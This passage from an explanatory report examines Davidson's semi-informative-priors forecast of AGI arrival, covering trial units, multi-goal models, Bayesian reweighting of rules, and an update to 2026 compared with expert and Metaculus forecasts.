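If the conclusion is right, progress would gradually slow after a freeze in both staff and compute. This is a reason to prefer counting inputs over counting years, though it doesn't show which input to count. This evidence isn't fully independent of the other evidence, since Whitfill is an author on all three papers.

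### No unit has a constant chance

With any of these units, including the joint one, the method assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. Critics of the method find this unreasonable whatever the unit. For example, thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on an electric light bulb for centuries without success, because they had no electricity supply. By the early nineteenth century people could make a wire glow, and a few decades later several inventors had working bulbs. The chance of success was practically zero for most of history, then rose steeply once the prerequisites were in place.

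A constant chance of success per trial may describe the last few years of a search quite well and still be wrong for the whole effort. Thomas Edison's team tested thousands of materials for a filament, with little idea before each test whether it would work. But the hard prerequisites already existed by the time they ran those tests.

Davidson tested how much this matters by dividing AGI into several parts. In one model, researchers have to achieve a number of independent goals in any order, and each goal has its own chance per year. He set these chances so that AGI was as likely to arrive in the first 100 years as in his simple model. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the simple model, the chance of AGI by 2036 was:

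| Number of separate goals | 1 (the simple model) | 2 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

Extra goals raise the forecast because they shift probability from the early decades to later ones. The yearly chances are within a factor of two of the simple model's after about 35 years, or about 50 if the steps must happen in a fixed order.

This is a good answer for someone who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived. She can't tell whether one goal remains or all of them, so the answer averages over the possibilities. The two-goal model shows what happens if she knows how many remain.

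| What the forecaster knows in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| At least one of the two goals remains | 5.4% |
| Exactly one remains | 8.9% |
| Both remain | 0.8% |

If both goals remain, the 8.9% chance of reaching one has to be multiplied by itself, and the forecast drops to less than a fifth of the simple model's. Anyone convinced that AGI still needs two unrelated breakthroughs has a strong reason to reject the simple model's forecast. Davidson can reply that his prior deliberately leaves out this kind of evidence, but it must still be added afterwards, and it could matter more than the choice between years and research effort as the trial unit.

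The agreement also depends on keeping the chance for the first 100 years fixed. Davidson mentions a pessimistic alternative, with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and 100 goals, that matches the simple model over the first 500 years. It gives about a 0.1% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 1.5% in the simple model. He thinks it would be reasonable to give this version some weight, but not to be confident in it.

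His models also use the same unit for every goal. One missing part of AGI might need larger training runs, while another needs ideas that take years to mature. A compute freeze would block the first part no matter how long researchers worked, and faster compute growth wouldn't speed up the second.

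## Combining the units and updating them to 2026

A forecaster who can't tell whether time, research or compute drives progress can run all three calculations and average the results, with more weight on the units she finds more plausible. Those weights have to change over time, because the calculations gave different probabilities of AGI by 2020, and its absence counts more heavily against the ones that gave higher probabilities.

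### Why the weights can't stay fixed

Davidson explains this with a red button whose behavior was set by a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is the average of the two, 40.5%. If the first press is silent, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of heads to 17% and the chance of a pop on the next press to 14%.

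His second example shows that fixed weights are also inconsistent. Alex gives 50% weight to the theory that the button makes a sound half the time and 50% to the theory that it never does. If he keeps those weights after every silent press, he gives each press a 25% chance of a sound. The chance of at least one sound in three presses is then 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, although he gives only a 50% chance that the button can make a sound. A bookmaker could sell him a set of bets that loses money however the button behaves. If Alex instead updates the weights after each silent press, the chances for the three presses are 25%, 17% and 10%. The chance of at least one sound is then 44%, the same as he gets by averaging his two theories over all three presses.

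Davidson had thought this reweighting was optional until he worked through such examples. For AGI, each combination of a unit, a first-trial probability and a starting date is one rule for forecasting. A rule's new weight is proportional to

**old weight × *b* / (*b* + *n*)**

where the fraction is the probability the rule gave to *n* failures in a row. With *b* at 299, the chance of reaching 2020 without AGI was 82% for calendar years and 24% for compute with *X* = 1, where one doubling of compute is worth as much as one doubling of research. If both rules start at 50%, the compute rule falls to 22%, or 23% in Davidson's own calculation.

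He ran this comparison for several rules, pairing each with the calendar-year rule. For the compute rules, he assumed a $100 billion training run by 2036.

| Rule that starts with half the weight | Its weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort, 11% growth | 44% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Research effort, 21% growth | 38% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Research effort, 21% growth, counted from 2000 | 48% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
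| Compute, *X* = 5 | 43% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| Compute, *X* = 1 | 23% | 13% | 8.3% |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 38% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Compute, evolutionary anchor | 55% | 13% | 14% |

Reweighting affects the *X* = 1 rule most, which gave AGI the highest probability. The evolutionary anchor even gains a little weight, because its count starts at 10²¹ FLOP and includes hardly any failures. (The formula gives it 52%, and would give Davidson's 55% if there were no failures.) A forecaster can therefore protect an aggressive rule from six decades of evidence by starting the count after them, so she needs an independent reason for starting late.

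The same method works for uncertainty about the first-trial probability. Equal weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 give a 9.5% chance of AGI by 2036 if the weights stay fixed. Reweighting lowers this to 5.4%, because the weight on 1/10 falls from a third to 7.4%. With only 1/100 and 1/1000 included, reweighting lowers the forecast from 5.2% to 4.4%.

Each rule already lowers its estimate after failures, so reweighting the rules as well could make the combined estimate fall too far. Davidson checked this using half a virtual success. A single rule that starts at 1/300 a year falls to 1/500 after 100 failures, while an equal mix of 1/200 and 1/600, which also starts at 1/300, falls to 1/550. Raising the mix's virtual successes from 0.5 to 0.65 removes the difference, so the problem is small.

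A forecaster can also put some weight on AGI being impossible, a hypothesis that no number of failures can count against. Davidson tried giving it an initial weight of 20% and putting the rest on a calendar-year rule.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 if it is certainly possible | With 20% on impossible | Weight on impossible in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
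| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

The last row has a lower forecast than the two above it because someone who expected AGI within about a decade has to explain why it didn't come, and impossibility soon becomes her best explanation. Davidson finds it implausible that the record should move anyone so far towards thinking AGI is impossible. He takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100.

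### Davidson's central mix

Davidson's central forecast starts with 30% on each of the three units and 10% on AGI being impossible. He thinks research and compute trials rest on more speculative reasoning but also use more information, and he finds these considerations about equally persuasive. The 10% also allows for the pessimistic view that AGI has so many separate parts that a century of work has almost no chance of finishing them. He also built a low mix and a high mix, each with several inputs chosen to push the forecast in the same direction.

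| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth of research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
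| Cost of the largest run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5.3% | 20% | 35% |

He rounds the 2036 results to 1%, 8% and 18%. The central forecast for 2100 is low partly because he assumes research growth slows to 4.3% a year after 2036 and spending on the largest run stops rising. According to Epoch AI's summary, his distribution reaches 10% in about 2044 and 50% after 2100.

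In the central mix, the whole 15% for a late start goes to the evolutionary anchor. If the other half of the compute weight goes to the *X* = 5 rule, the formulas give 7.2% by 2036. Although the mix looks evenly balanced between three units, nearly two fifths of that probability comes from the evolutionary anchor, which is a single biological estimate. Moving the anchor's weight to the *X* = 5 rule lowers the forecast to 5.8%.

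### Changing one input at a time

Averages like these don't show which choice affects the forecast most. The next table gives Davidson's forecasts, starting with the basic calendar-year forecast and changing a single input from it in each row.

| Change from the baseline | AGI by 2036 | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (calendar years, 1/300, start in 1956) | 4.2% | 1.0 |
| Unit: research effort | 7.9% | 1.9 |
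| Unit: compute, *X* = 5, average of the two spending levels | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Unit: compute, *X* = 1, $100 billion run | 22% | 5.2 |
| First-trial probability: 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| First-trial probability: 1/100 | 8.9% | 2.1 |
| Start: 2000 | 4.8% | 1.1 |
| Start: 5000 BC, years weighted by population | 2.9% | 0.7 |
| Virtual successes: 0.5 | 3.6% | 0.9 |

Raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the forecast by six, while switching from years to compute at *X* = 5 slightly more than doubles it. The first-trial probability therefore matters more than the unit for a forecaster who accepts the central exchange rate.

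The order reverses when the number of trials counted, past and future, is much larger than *b*, as it is at *X* = 1 with a $100 billion run. In that case, a forecaster who starts at 1/1000 raises her forecast tenfold by switching from years to compute. Moving from 1/1000 to 1/100 after the switch less than doubles it.

The starting date seems to make little difference in this table, but it matters more when combined with other changes, such as a higher first-trial probability or a count of research effort.

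### The forecast after 2026

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, Davidson's 64 calendar-year failures become 70, and ten of his 16 years up to the end of 2036 remain. The figures in the next table are this report's calculations using Davidson's formulas. They use Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the compute record.

| Unit | First-trial probability 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
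|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.9% | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Research effort, 11% growth | 2.1% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| Compute, *X* = 5, growing 2.5-fold a year | 3.4% | 7.6% | 12% |
| Compute, *X* = 5, growing fivefold a year | 5.9% | 13% | 19% |

At a first-trial probability of 1/300, switching the trial unit from calendar years to compute with fivefold growth now multiplies the forecast by nearly five. That is almost as large as the change in the calendar-year forecast across the whole range of first-trial probabilities. The unit matters more than it did in 2021 because the inputs have grown at very different rates. Updating the estimate of research growth has a smaller effect. At 1/300, the forecast is 4.4% if research grows by 8.8% a year, as in recent publication counts, and 6.2% if it grows by 17% a year, as the broadest headcount implies.

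The biological versions of the compute count rise further. With fivefold growth, the evolutionary anchor gives 21%. The log-uniform case, which spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty orders of magnitude from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, gives 36%. Developers have covered 5.7 of those twenty and would cover another 7.0 by the end of 2036.

Fivefold growth a year can't realistically last another ten years, partly because it has relied on longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that their length has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit that developers may reach around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, growth would slow to 3.6-fold a year unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

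Chip supply sets a tighter limit. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also points out that once leading developers can't take a larger share of that supply, they would need chip production to speed up, when the industry's capital spending is already near $1 trillion a year.

The next table compares several paths, with *b* at 299. The costs are based on the assumption that computing power per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year from Grok 4's level. The last column uses Davidson's central weights, updated for the lack of AGI by the end of 2026.

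| Growth of the largest run, 2027 to 2036 | Cost of the largest run in 2036 | Compute trials, *X* = 5 | Log-uniform | Central mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | $90 trillion | 13% | 36% | 7.0% |
| 3.6-fold a year | $3 trillion | 10% | 29% | 6.2% |
| Fivefold until 2030, then 2.5-fold | $1.4 trillion | 9.7% | 27% | 6.0% |
| 2.5-fold a year | $90 billion | 7.6% | 21% | 5.2% |
| 1.49-fold a year (flat spending) | $490 million | 3.5% | 9.0% | 3.6% |

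The fourth row is the easiest to defend because it requires neither an unprecedented budget nor an end to spending growth. It puts the compute forecast at about 8%, well below the 13% from extending the trend. The central mix changes less than either compute column because nearly three quarters of its weight is on years, research effort and impossibility.

In 2021, Davidson calculated that his central forecast for AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. Most of the drop comes from having only 11 years left instead of 16. In the reconstructed mix, reducing the original 7.2% in proportion to the time left gives 5.0%, and updating on the extra failures lowers it only to 4.9%.

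His calculation also assumed a much slower rise in compute than has occurred. A $1 billion run in 2036, together with the price drop he expected, would have raised the record by 4.3 orders of magnitude in 16 years. By 2025, Grok 4 had already raised it by 3.2. If compute had risen evenly along his path, the central mix would be at 4.4% after 2026. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, the mix is at 5.2%, and if it grows fivefold a year, the mix is at 7.0%, almost where it started. In the fivefold case, compute grows more in the next ten years than he had expected in all sixteen.

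### Next to other forecasts from 2026

Forecasters who look at current AI systems are far more confident. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its expert panel gave a median 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one.

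These forecasts are for different events. The Institute's panel considered AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which requires more skill than Davidson's definition. But Davidson also requires that AGI cost no more than a human. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, which shows how much the wording can matter even on one site.

But the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain. Multiplying the panel's two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The central mix gives 9% to 11% by the same date if compute grows 2.5-fold to fivefold a year until 2036 and then rises only because hardware gets cheaper. By October 2032, the mix gives 3% to 4%, compared with 50% on Metaculus.

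A forecaster who starts from the mix would need more evidence to reach the other forecasts. To raise her probability of AGI by 2050 from about 10% to 40%, she would need evidence about six times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. To reach even odds of AGI by October 2032, she would need evidence 20 to 30 times as likely if AGI is coming by that date as if it isn't.

Such evidence has to come from information that Davidson's method excludes. For example, in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Davidson's method excludes this trend because it uses only yearly information on staff, compute and the absence of AGI.

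Davidson expected evidence about AI systems to lower the forecast for the first few years, because the systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. He wrote that the size of the reduction depends on how large the gap is, how fast it is closing and how steady the forecaster expects progress to be. Systems that finish tasks of several hours are closer to AGI than those of 2021, so this reason for lowering the forecast has weakened. He also mentions economic evidence on both sides. Income per person in the United States has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which makes a sudden acceleration from AGI seem less likely. However, several models fitted to the much longer history of world output predict faster growth this century.

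He also lists expert surveys as a reason to raise the forecast, but the surveys and the prior rely on some of the same evidence. Respondents already know that compute has grown quickly and that nobody has built AGI. A forecaster who has counted compute trials and then moves all the way to the survey result counts some of that information twice.
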